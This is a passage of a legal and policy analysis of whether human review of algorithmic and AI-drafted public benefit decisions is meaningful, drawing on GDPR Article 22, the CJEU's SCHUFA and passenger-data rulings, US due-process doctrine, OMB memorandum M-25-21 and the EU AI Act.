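The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites the Austrian litigation to support its view that controllers must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. Its footnote names the Federal Administrative Court, but the case number belongs to the Supreme Administrative Court's judgment. Before a launch, training and instructions are useful evidence of what the agency intends its staff to do. Once the system is running, they count for less than records of what staff have done. The Polish advisers, for example, had written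 permission to disagree, but that permission does not show how often they did.

### Checking airline passengers

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the CJEU described a reviewer's job in more detail than it later did in *SCHUFA*. The case concerned a directive under which airlines send passengers' data to a special unit in each member state. Software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive requires staff to review each match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

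The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 this review had shown that at least five out of six people identified by the software were false matches. It required member states to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria that enable them to check whether the passenger might really be involved in such a crime and whether the software had discriminated. The unit must document its reviews, and if a reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's.

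These duties come from the passenger-data directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so they do not automatically apply to a benefit agency under Article 22. They do help explain what "considering the case" could involve. A reviewer has to confirm that the name on the screen matches the name in the database, but she also has to ask whether the match supports the conclusion drawn from it. Nobody asked that about the foreign students in the American SEVIS cases.

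The Court also refused to allow self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human intervention, and observed that people may be unable to challenge a result if nobody can explain it. The Dutch regulator relied on this part of the judgment in its 2024 advice. It concluded that an agency may not use a selection rule whose criteria can't be properly tested, such as the weights in a neural network, because a person would have no effective way to show discrimination. Having an official review each case would not solve that problem, since the official could not explain the selection either.

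### What override rates show

An agency that wants to prove that its reviews are meaningful will probably start with how often officials reject the program's recommendation and how long they spend on a file. The rejection rate proves little, as an invented example shows. Suppose three offices use design C, in which an official accepts or rejects each recommendation to stop a payment, and each office receives 1,000 recommendations.

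| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| South | 200 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| West | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The North and South offices have the same override rate, but officials in the North caught every mistake the program made, while those in the South missed 190 people who should have kept their benefits. The rate depends on the program's accuracy as well as the reviewers' care, so the agency can learn little from it without knowing how often the program is wrong.

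The West office's figures are what one would expect if its officials rejected one in ten recommendations at random, perhaps because a manager had set a target, even though they appear to be the most independent. They corrected 10 mistakes and made 90 new ones, so the office ended up with 180 wrong results, compared with the 100 that the program alone would have produced. A high rejection rate can also be a sign of a bad program. In the passenger-data case, reviewers rejected over 80 percent of the matches, which suggests that they were doing their job and that the software was inaccurate. The EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

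Agreement rates from real systems are just as ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgment. The high rate could also mean that the system was usually right. The Dutch regulator likewise regards the override rate as a starting point for investigation.

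### What minutes per file show

An official who averages five minutes per file could have spent five minutes on every case, or two minutes on each of 90 simple files and 32 minutes on each of 10 difficult ones. The second approach may be more careful, as long as the 90 files really were simple. If the program sorted the files into simple and difficult, the official may have left the most important judgment to it.

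Reviewers need the authority to change the result as well as time to consider the case. An official might spend half an hour reading the doctor's report and conclude that the woman with the spinal injury can't work, but still stop her benefit because the official's manager has told staff to follow every score above 80.

Review times and acceptance rates are better evidence that review isn't meaningful than that it is. If a typical file has 60 pages and officials spend 40 seconds on each file, they aren't reading the files. If a program is known to be wrong in 5 percent of cases and officials accept all of its 20,000 recommendations, they have missed about 1,000 mistakes. An agency would find it very hard to explain figures like these, regardless of what its training manual required.

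A better test is to have officials decide some cases before they see the program's output. Suppose they agree with the program in 99 percent of cases when they see its recommendation first, but in only 85 percent of similar cases when they decide first. The recommendation then appears to change the result in about one case in seven. Officials may be rubber-stamping it, or it may have helped them notice something they had overlooked. To find out which, the agency would have to look at those cases and ask the officials why they followed the recommendation.

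This comparison also helps with a difficulty in *SCHUFA*. Careful officials who check a very accurate program will agree with it in almost all cases, just as the German banks did. It would make little sense to call their decisions automated because of that agreement. "Draws strongly" is better read as meaning reliance. An official who would have reached the same result from the file alone agrees with the program but does not rely on it. The CJEU did not need to distinguish agreement from reliance, because the Wiesbaden court's question already assumed that the lender drew strongly on the score.

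### Designs B and C

Design C produces a solely automated decision if the official sees only a line saying that the woman's condition has improved and clicks "accept". The official does not have the relevant data, so her review would not be meaningful even with a generous time limit and a respectable override rate. The agency could make it meaningful by giving her the whole file, including the doctor's report, and telling her which answers or codes led to the recommendation. She would need enough medical knowledge to assess this information, and time to call the doctor if something was unclear. Rejecting the recommendation should also take no more effort than accepting it, because she has an incentive to agree if she must write a page of reasons to reject it and none to accept it.

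Design B has a stronger claim to meaningful human review because the official reads the file and makes the decision herself. It can still fail if her instructions attach a fixed result to the score, or if she has so many files that she only has time to look at the score. Showing her the score only after she has recorded a provisional view would make it easier to tell whether she relies on it. She could still change her mind, and the log would record the change and her reasons.

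The agency can't fix a failed review by checking a sample of cases later. If supervisors examine 10 percent of the files after the payments have stopped, they may discover faults in the program, but nobody has considered the other 90 percent. The Dutch regulator explains that human review counts under Article 22 only if a person steps in after the program produces its result and before that result affects the claimant.

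If the review fails, the agency is back in the position of design A and needs a law that authorizes the automated decision.

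## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Human review protects a claimant only if the reviewer notices when the program is wrong. Article 22 and the American hearing cases both rely on reviewers to do this, but researchers have found that people often miss a program's errors and sometimes override correct results. Officials also make many mistakes without software, so a program with an unreliable reviewer may still make fewer mistakes than officials did before it was introduced.

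### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms' advice and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

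Human reviewers have trusted automated results both too much and too little. London police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A judge may be right to depart from a score, because it leaves out things she has to weigh, but that doesn't explain why the departures differed by race.

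Training and explanations, which many policies recommend, did not solve the problem. Automation bias persisted even after people were trained and told to verify the output. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. But Green also reports that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

Green's second objection is that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough for that purpose.

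Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system and away from those who chose it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders chose to use the system.

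Green would require an agency to justify a high-stakes tool in writing before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the tool suits the decision, and use experiments with the staff who will do the work to show that they can actually oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

### When a second opinion makes things worse

A careful official can still do harm by overriding a program that is more accurate than she is. Suppose the program decides 900 of 1,000 files correctly, the official working alone would decide 800 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 260 files. The program will be right on about 180 of those and the official on about 80. If she overrides the program whenever they disagree, wrong decisions will double from 100 to 200.

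To improve the results, the reviewer has to know when she is likely to be right in disagreeing with the program. She may know this when she has information that the program lacked, such as the description of pain in the doctor's report on the woman with the spinal injury. She doesn't need to be better than the program at predicting who can work. Green's argument that checking an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own is most convincing when the reviewer and the program have the same data.

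### Whom do officials believe?

In a series of Dutch experiments, researchers gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants the prediction came from an algorithm and others it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

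A second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, had the same result. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers called this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment of 1,345 civil servants, run soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

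These experiments tested whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert. People who equally often follow bad advice from either would show no automation bias on this measure, but they would still approve the algorithm's mistakes.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers were also selective, following recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers may well reject a faulty recommendation that surprises them but are unlikely to stop one that matches their own prejudice.

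Staff can also trust software too little. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes software that Connecticut introduced in 2021 to prepare food-assistance renewals. Staff did not have to verify its work on the cases it cleared, yet the average time to a decision rose. Officials thought that poorly trained staff distrusted the software and repeated its work. Some workers thought its requests for individual review were notes from a colleague who was avoiding work.

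### Checking text that a language model wrote

An official who checks a draft decision has to find what is false or missing in several pages of fluent prose. Doctors do something similar when they review a language model's draft replies to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in such replies. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as false statements.

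The physicians were checking text in their own field, so expertise evidently does not guarantee that a reviewer will notice an error. The rate may differ for benefit decisions, because an official may have more time than a doctor answering messages but also a much longer file to compare with the draft.

Omissions are a particular danger in legal decisions. A draft that leaves out the doctor's description of the woman's pain could be accurate in every sentence and still reach the wrong result. To catch the omission, the official would have to read the file and look for what is missing from the draft, because checking each sentence against the file would not reveal it.

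An agency might have a second language model check the first one's drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this approach on clinical notes and found that models had particular trouble detecting omissions. It also tested five remedies: changing what the model checked, how it answered, how many votes it got, or how the prompt was worded, and letting an optimizer rewrite the prompt. None made the model good enough at identifying which individual notes had something missing.

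A draft may also contain errors where a reviewer doesn't expect them. Ho and colleagues asked five state unemployment agencies' chatbots, all of which appeared to use generative AI, eleven questions each. The chatbots did well on questions about whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job, which call for some legal judgment, but struggled with dates and arithmetic. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that a claimant's total earnings had to be at least 1.5 times those in her best quarter. It then concluded that $7,000 was not enough for someone whose best quarter was $3,000, although the threshold was $4,500. An official who concentrated on the difficult legal question and skimmed the arithmetic would have missed this error.

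Performance also varied widely between states. The chatbots in Indiana and Mississippi answered ten of the eleven questions correctly, while South Dakota's answered three. No official reviewed these answers before the public saw them, so the results measure only the software's performance. They suggest that an agency cannot judge how much checking its own tool needs from how well another state's tool performs.

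The Dutch regulator recommends that officials sometimes decide before seeing the machine's answer, which is one of the more promising remedies. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after committing to a preliminary decision. Those experiments concerned predictions rather than drafts, but an agency could adapt the method by having the official read the file and note her conclusion and main reasons before opening the draft. If the draft left out the woman's pain, the official could find the omission by checking it against her notes.

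Catching a machine's mistakes takes time, and agencies often buy such tools to save time. Nevada planned to use one that analyzes transcripts and evidence from unemployment appeals and recommends a decision, which would reportedly cut the work from several hours to five minutes. Officials told the press that a human referee would review every decision. But a referee who spent only five minutes on a case could not read a long transcript and would have to rely on the tool's account of the testimony.

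### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used software to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong. For part of that period, the software counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they received no explanation of why a family had scored highly.

A person therefore opened each of these files, but could not tell whether the reason for suspicion was sound, or even lawful. She could only look for something wrong. The rules were complicated, so a diligent official could often find a missing signature or a small contribution that the parents had not paid. Each discovery would seem to confirm the score. The same mistakes in low-scoring files were likely to go unnoticed because fewer people looked for them.

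Until 2019, the highest administrative court upheld a strict reading of the law under which a small mistake could cost a family its entire benefit for the year. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and later that year the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using nationality in the scoring.

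The software was only one cause. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agencies those parents used. Telling officials the reasons for a score could have exposed the use of nationality. But officials following the courts' interpretation of the law at the time would still have demanded full repayment from a family that had made a small mistake.

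### How often officials err on their own

Many public offices perform badly even when people make the decisions. According to figures from Ho and colleagues, states made the wrong decision or failed to follow the right procedure in 45 percent of food-assistance denials in 2023. The US Department of Labor audits samples of unemployment decisions and considers a state's work acceptable if 75 percent pass, a standard that states met only about half the time between 2010 and 2019. Officials also disagree with one another, as the Social Security judges' very different grant rates show.

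A process run by people can violate due process too. Missouri required food-assistance applicants to complete interviews but had too few staff to conduct them. People waited for hours on the phone without reaching anyone, and the state then denied their applications because they had not been interviewed. A federal court ordered the state to report its waiting times and the share of denials due to missed interviews.

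The useful comparison is therefore between the office without the program and the office with the program, its reviewers and its appeals. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a trial of this kind in child protection, which randomly assigned households to two groups. Social workers saw the children's risk scores for one group but not the other, and otherwise followed nearly the same procedure. A family that came to their attention again stayed in its original group. Unlike agreement rates, this design measures how the scores change workers' decisions and what happens to the children.

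The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) attempted a similar comparison. In 1987 federal auditors found that its telephone staff gave wrong or incomplete answers to 38 percent of questions. The IRS set up its own program of test calls, and in 1989 it tested software that guided staff through the questions to ask each taxpayer. Early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. The auditors objected that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, so it was unclear what had caused the improvement. The White House budget office refused to keep funding the project without more testing. The IRS kept measuring its staff's accuracy and reported that they answered about 90 percent of tax-law questions correctly in 2023.

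Comparing human and machine error rates can mislead if they count different things. During the pandemic, Wisconsin used a machine-learning model to clear a backlog of unemployment claims that staff had put on hold. An official later said the model had made "no mistakes", but state auditors reported projected error rates of 5.5 to 26.8 percent, depending on the week. Those rates are lower than the 29 to 33 percent of human decisions that failed the federal quality test. This doesn't necessarily mean the model was better than people, because a decision can fail that test merely for an inadequate explanation, as Ho and colleagues point out.

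The type of error also matters. Wisconsin's model could release a payment or leave the claim for a person, but it could not refuse payment, so its mistakes could cost the state money but did not deny anyone a benefit.

### Should testing be part of fair procedure?

Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should have a legal duty to measure how well their AI systems perform. *Mathews v. Eldridge* requires weighing the risk of wrongful deprivation, which neither an agency nor a court can do properly without measured error rates. Lawsuits tend to focus on the wording of notices and the facts of a few claims, as the long litigation over Michigan's MiDAS program did. They seldom examine how the agency designed and supervised the system.

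They think an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably already violates due process, and probably acts arbitrarily under *State Farm* by ignoring an important aspect of the problem. They acknowledge that no existing law explicitly requires evaluation, and a federal agency could reply that courts may not invent procedures that Congress did not require. A claimant would do better to argue that the agency had no evidence for trusting the program than that it skipped a mandatory test.

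How much testing an agency needs would depend on the risk. Software that digitizes documents might need only a basic accuracy test and occasional spot checks. A program that decides claims would need field trials, bias tests, continuous monitoring and regular comparisons with human decisions. The agency should first measure how its existing staff perform, so it has a baseline for the comparison.

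One objection is that such a duty would burden only agencies that try to modernize. An office that answers half its calls wrongly could carry on without testing anything, while one that wanted a better system would have to pay for studies. To address this, Ho and colleagues would let agencies run small pilots without a full evaluation if claimants had a fallback, and would emphasize monitoring after launch. A rule could also require agencies to evaluate their manual processes, although that would cost more.

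Green would require the main test before launch. If a decision needs a lot of discretion or the algorithm is not trustworthy, people would by default decide without it until research showed a benefit. Ho and colleagues doubt that tests before launch can predict how a system will perform with real claimants. Both concerns are reasonable, and which should prevail depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. A program like Wisconsin's, which can only approve claims, can be tested in use at little risk to claimants. If a program can stop a disability benefit, the agency should have good evidence before launch, because otherwise it will discover the program's faults after people have lost money they need for rent.

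### What a test based on error rates would gain and lose

A court that looked at error rates could protect people who never appeal. It would have no reason to credit an agency just because an official clicked to approve a decision, since a reviewer who caught nothing would leave the error rate unchanged. Agencies would then have a reason to find out which kinds of review work and drop the rest.

Someone must first decide which results were wrong. When a decision requires judgment, as many disability claims do, an auditor who disagrees with the program may be mistaken. The agency could have two experts independently decide a sample of cases without seeing the program's answers. If the experts disagreed in 15 percent of cases, a program that disagreed with one of them equally often would not clearly be worse than the experts.

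Another difficulty is that the federal audits of unemployment decisions examine as few as 60 cases per state each quarter. A state whose true pass rate was exactly 75 percent could easily score between 64 and 86 percent by chance, so a court should not draw strong conclusions from one bad quarter.

A lower average error rate can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5 percent of 10,000 eligible claimants, or 500 people. A new program wrongly refuses 2 percent of 9,000 claimants but 20 percent of the other 1,000, who have unusual medical histories. Total wrongful refusals fall to 380, but those in the smaller group rise from 50 to 200. An agency would discover this only if it measured that group separately, and it may not know in advance which groups to measure.

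High average accuracy gives no remedy to a person whose own case was decided wrongly. Ho and colleagues accept that accuracy is only one purpose of due process and would also measure waiting times and whether claimants understand and can use the system. In the EU, an agency that proved its program made fewer mistakes than its staff would have a good argument for authorization, but would still need parliament to grant it.

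## May an official sign a decision that an AI drafted?

Neither US federal law nor EU law has a general rule against signing a decision that software wrote. Officials have always signed text that other people wrote, and using a language model to turn an official's own conclusions into a readable letter is much like having a junior lawyer write it. Design D is a harder case because the draft already contains the findings, the conclusion and the reasons when the official receives it.

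### What the tools write

Agencies seldom describe their software as writing decisions. Most of the tools they disclose produce output that an official uses in reaching a decision.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability benefits to veterans, uses machine learning to fill in parts of draft memos about a veteran's exposure to toxic chemicals. According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026), completing such a memo by hand can take 30 to 60 minutes. VA's spokesman said that the department's staff, not the tool, decide claims. But a claim can depend on whether the veteran was exposed, so an employee who accepts a prefilled memo without reading it may have accepted the finding that decides the claim.

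VA listed 367 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory. Of these, 28 involved processing government benefits, and most of those were not yet in operation. The planned tools include one that summarizes documents for claims staff and another, AICES, that indexes evidence of a veteran's diagnosis, its severity and its connection to military service.

In 2025, the Social Security Administration (SSA) introduced a chatbot for its employees and told them to use it for writing and summarizing content, research and coding, according to GovExec's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025). An older tool, Insight, reverses the roles in design D. People write the disability decision, and the software analyzes the text and alerts them to possible quality problems before the case moves on, according to an SSA inventory (2024).

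US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for residence, asylum and citizenship, uses a program called the Evidence Classifier to process the documents that applicants submit (Cozen O'Connor, *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications*, 2026). State Department consular staff can draft communications and look up internal policy with StateChat, a generative AI platform (Mondaq, *The US Government's Expanding Use of AI in Immigration Adjudications*). Some immigration lawyers have received requests for evidence that read as if software had drafted them. Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* calls these reports unverified and says the company knows of no public evidence that AI writes USCIS decisions.

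Software can supply the substance of a decision that an official writes. Frankel (2026), in a law review article, reports that USCIS uses AI tools to increase the number of asylum applications it labels frivolous. An officer who writes her own refusal but adopts that label without checking it has still accepted the software's conclusion.

The inventories also leave gaps. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides what agencies must list, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require them to report each use of common off-the-shelf AI products individually unless the use is "high-impact". If a caseworker drafts refusals with an ordinary office chatbot and the agency has not classified that use as high-impact, the public may never learn of it.

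The German state of Baden-Württemberg has developed an assistant called F13, which summarizes documents and drafts text for its officials. Officials can use a general assistant like this to write a speech, a file note or a refusal, so readers can tell little from the tool's name about its role in a decision. Nevada's planned tool for unemployment appeals, which recommends an outcome to a human referee, is much closer to design D than most of the tools that federal agencies have disclosed.

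### Signing what other people wrote

Under the presumption of regularity, American courts assume that officials have properly done their duty unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the Supreme Court applied the presumption to an official who had approved the private sale of patents seized from Germans during the First World War, and assumed that he had known the material facts.

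Staff routinely draft decisions in adjudication. Social Security judges usually decide a case first, then send instructions to a decision writer. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a staff attorney usually studies the file and drafts the decision before the judge reviews and signs it, so the attorney often proposes the outcome as well as the wording. The *Morgan* cases allowed subordinates to sift and analyze evidence, as long as the person who decided had considered it.

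Two Supreme Court cases about judges help show where this tolerance might end. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge announced that a woman had won her sex discrimination case against a city and outlined his reasons. He then had her lawyer draft detailed findings and gave the city a chance to respond. The Supreme Court criticized copying a party's draft but treated the findings as the judge's own.

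In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), a Georgia judge had privately asked the state's lawyers to write an opinion rejecting a condemned prisoner's claims, and had signed it unchanged. The prisoner said the opinion recounted evidence from a witness who did not exist. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that the lower courts could reconsider whether the findings deserved the usual deference. The Court noted that it had never approved the adoption of findings whose text suggested that the judge might not have read them.

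The comparison with software is imperfect because both drafts came from lawyers with a side to defend, and a language model has no client. But a language model can invent a medical test or a court case, and an official who signs a letter containing one has left the same kind of evidence as the Georgia judge.

An agency could argue that a decision is legally the signing official's own if she considered the case, whoever drafted it. Having a human drafter should not make the decision valid if she signed it without considering the case. This argument is probably right as a matter of doctrine, and a court would have little reason to reject an AI draft that an official had checked against the file.

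The comparison with staff-drafted decisions does not account for careless signers. If a judge signs a staff attorney's draft unread, at least one trained employee has studied the file, and the agency can question or discipline that employee, but if an official signs a model's draft unread, nobody has considered the case. The presumption of regularity therefore does much less harm when a person drafted the decision than when the signature is the only human contribution.

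The presumption also rests partly on experience of how officials normally behave. Courts have long experience with staff drafting but almost none with officials who review fluent machine drafts all day. In the experiment described earlier, doctors missed most of the errors that researchers had planted in such drafts. This is a good reason to require less evidence to overcome the presumption when software drafted the decision. No court has yet adopted such a rule, and the presumption's other basis, respect for the executive branch, applies whichever tools officials use.

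A separate problem is that the drafted reasons may be invented. When a model writes "the claimant can work because her mobility has improved", it is generating more text, not recording how it reached its conclusion. A human drafter may rationalize too, but he can at least be asked what he relied on. Under *Chenery*, a court reviews the grounds on which the agency acted. The drafted reasons become the official's grounds if she considers them and agrees, but if she doesn't read them, a claimant could argue that nobody acted on those grounds.

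The agency would answer that an official who signs a decision adopts its text. In the humanities grants case, the judge held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications because officials had adopted them. An agency could use the same argument to claim the AI-drafted reasons as its own, but it would then have to defend every error in them.

The more statements a decision contains, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. VA told Congress in 2026 that its accuracy was over 94 percent, counting each issue in a claim separately. Counting whole claims, the figure was 83.31 percent, according to GovExec (2026). These figures cover VA's work generally, not its AI tools, but the same arithmetic applies to AI drafts. If each of 30 factual statements in a draft has a 99 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, about 26 percent of drafts will contain at least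 one false statement, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy.

### The White House memorandum

The federal government's main policy on the subject is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which OMB issued in April 2025 and numbered M-25-21. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and imposes extra duties on agencies for "high-impact" AI. A use of AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights and access to critical government services.

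An AI output can be "a principal basis" for a decision even if the decision has other principal bases. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for an ongoing benefit. To treat such a use as ordinary, an agency must explain in writing to its chief AI officer why the output is not a principal basis.

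For high-impact AI, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. It must also give affected people access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", for which it may use its existing appeals process. The woman with the spinal injury could already appeal against the end of her benefit, so this requirement might not help her. The Biden memorandum also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. M-25-21 does not, so a claimant may not know that there was an AI draft to complain about.

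The chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Limited pilot programs are exempt. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using any noncompliant system.

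Individuals cannot enforce the memorandum. OMB states in a footnote that it creates no rights or obligations for the public. A claimant could still use the memorandum indirectly. If an agency's tests had shown that a drafting tool often misread medical reports, she could cite those tests under *State Farm* as evidence that the agency had ignored an important problem. Her claim would rest on the APA, and the memorandum would matter only because it had led the agency to run the tests.

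M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when OPM, the federal government's personnel office, applied it to hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). OPM consulted OMB, but its views are not official OMB determinations and concern only hiring. They are still the most detailed federal account of when a person's signature counts.

In OPM's view, an AI draft is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the text, because her review then supplies the justification. If she adopts the draft without substantive, documented review, the draft supplies the justification and the use is high-impact. OPM calls this inquiry "functional, not formal" and takes the same approach to rejected applicants. The software's output is a principal basis for a rejection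 if the official's recorded reasons merely restate the software's and she has not verified them against the application.

This is close to the European idea of meaningful human review, but agencies apply it differently. An agency has to classify the tool by describing how officials use it. If it describes careful officials, the tool is not high-impact, and the agency doesn't have to do the monitoring that could show the officials are careless. OPM's model form partly deals with this by having the agency revisit its determination if tests or audits show that the review isn't working, but someone still has to carry out those checks.

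The Department of Homeland Security's records suggest that the high-impact classification deserves scrutiny. The department has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI, and it published its updated safeguards in July 2026, months after the deadline. *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the department's border agency removed an identity tool's high-impact label without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. For a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, the department marked the appeal requirement "not applicable". Neither tool drafts decisions, but a drafting tool would go through the same process.

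### Drafts before and after the decision

Under Article 22, the official's signature does not make a decision human if the draft determined the result. The test in *SCHUFA* was whether the recipient of a score "draws strongly" on it. An official can rely just as heavily on a draft refusal as on a score. She may rely on it more, because the draft also supplies reasons that she would otherwise have to think of herself.

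The CJEU has not decided a case on whether an official may sign a decision that an AI drafted. If *SCHUFA* extends to an agency that runs its own software, the answer depends on whether the official reached her own conclusion or simply adopted the draft's conclusion.

The answer often depends on whether the official decided before the AI wrote the draft. Suppose an official reads the file, decides to refuse, notes her reasons and has a model turn the notes into a letter. Article 22 does not apply, even if the model wrote every sentence, because she made the decision before the model produced any output she could have relied on.

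Suppose instead that she reads the file, types "refuse" and lets the model find the grounds. Article 22 would probably still not apply, because it concerns how the authority reached the decision, and she made that decision herself. The duty to give reasons would be harder to meet. In Germany, a written social security decision must state the main factual and legal grounds that led the authority to make it. Grounds that she had not thought of when she decided did not lead her to the decision. She could adopt them afterward, but only if she checked them and was willing to change her mind if they were wrong.

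Under German law, an authority can supply missing reasons later, even while a case is before the social court, and that court decides for itself whether the claimant can work. A claimant who proves that an AI invented the reasons may therefore get the defect acknowledged and still lose her benefit. An American agency has less freedom to supply new reasons because, under *Chenery*, courts generally judge its decision on the grounds it originally gave.

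EU institutions must also give reasons for their decisions, and national authorities have a similar duty when they apply EU law. None of these rules requires the signer to have written the text, but the reasons must be specific enough for the person affected to understand the decision and challenge it. A model's draft can fall short of this if it is fluent but so general that it would fit any claimant with back pain.

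### High-risk systems and minor tasks

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, regulates systems according to their purpose, even where a person makes the decision. The "high-risk" uses listed in its Annex III include evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits, deciding whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits, and helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.

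Under Article 6(3), a system on the list escapes the high-risk rules if it performs only a minor task, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory one, or if it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples from benefit and asylum cases:

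| What the system does | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Corrects grammar and terminology after the official has decided | Exempt |
| Summarizes medical reports that the official must also review | Exempt |
| Answers factual questions about the file, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Answers an official's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
| Recommends whether to grant a benefit | High-risk |
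| Adds legal or factual grounds that the official did not state | High-risk |

Design D is high-risk on this view. The draft contains a recommendation, and the software also profiles the woman by evaluating her health to judge whether she can work. Adding a human reviewer would not change the classification. The Commission says that human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, although it can help to show that the system's task is minor.

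The medical summary is the least convincing example. The Commission exempts it because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. But an official with a good summary has less reason to open the reports, and a summary that omits the woman's pain may determine the outcome even if it contains no recommendation. The exemption makes sense only where officials actually read the reports.

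An authority also can't avoid the rules by splitting design D into parts. If one program summarizes the file, another finds the legal rules and a third writes the letter, the Commission would assess them together when their combined output materially influences the decision. Under the AI Act, an organization that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of the system's provider. An agency that instructs staff to draft refusals with an office chatbot might therefore become responsible for the chatbot's design and testing as well as its use. The Commission would also treat the chatbot as high-risk from the start if its maker markets it for every purpose and does not clearly exclude high-risk ones.

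These guidelines are a draft from May 2026. The consultation closed in June, and the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting them, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). They will not bind courts even after the Commission adopts them.

If a system is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Another provision requires the authority using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a drafting tool, these duties might mean linking every finding to the page it came from and making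 the draft as easy to reject as to sign. The duties apply to the system and to how the authority organizes its work, so a single careless signature does not necessarily breach them.

### When the AI Act's rules apply

Most of these rules are not yet in force. The European Union postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III, Articles 6 and 14 and the other main rules on high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

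The AI Act will apply to systems already in service by December 2027 only once their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launches a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years without these duties. Developers release new models every few months, so that period could end much sooner if replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change in design.

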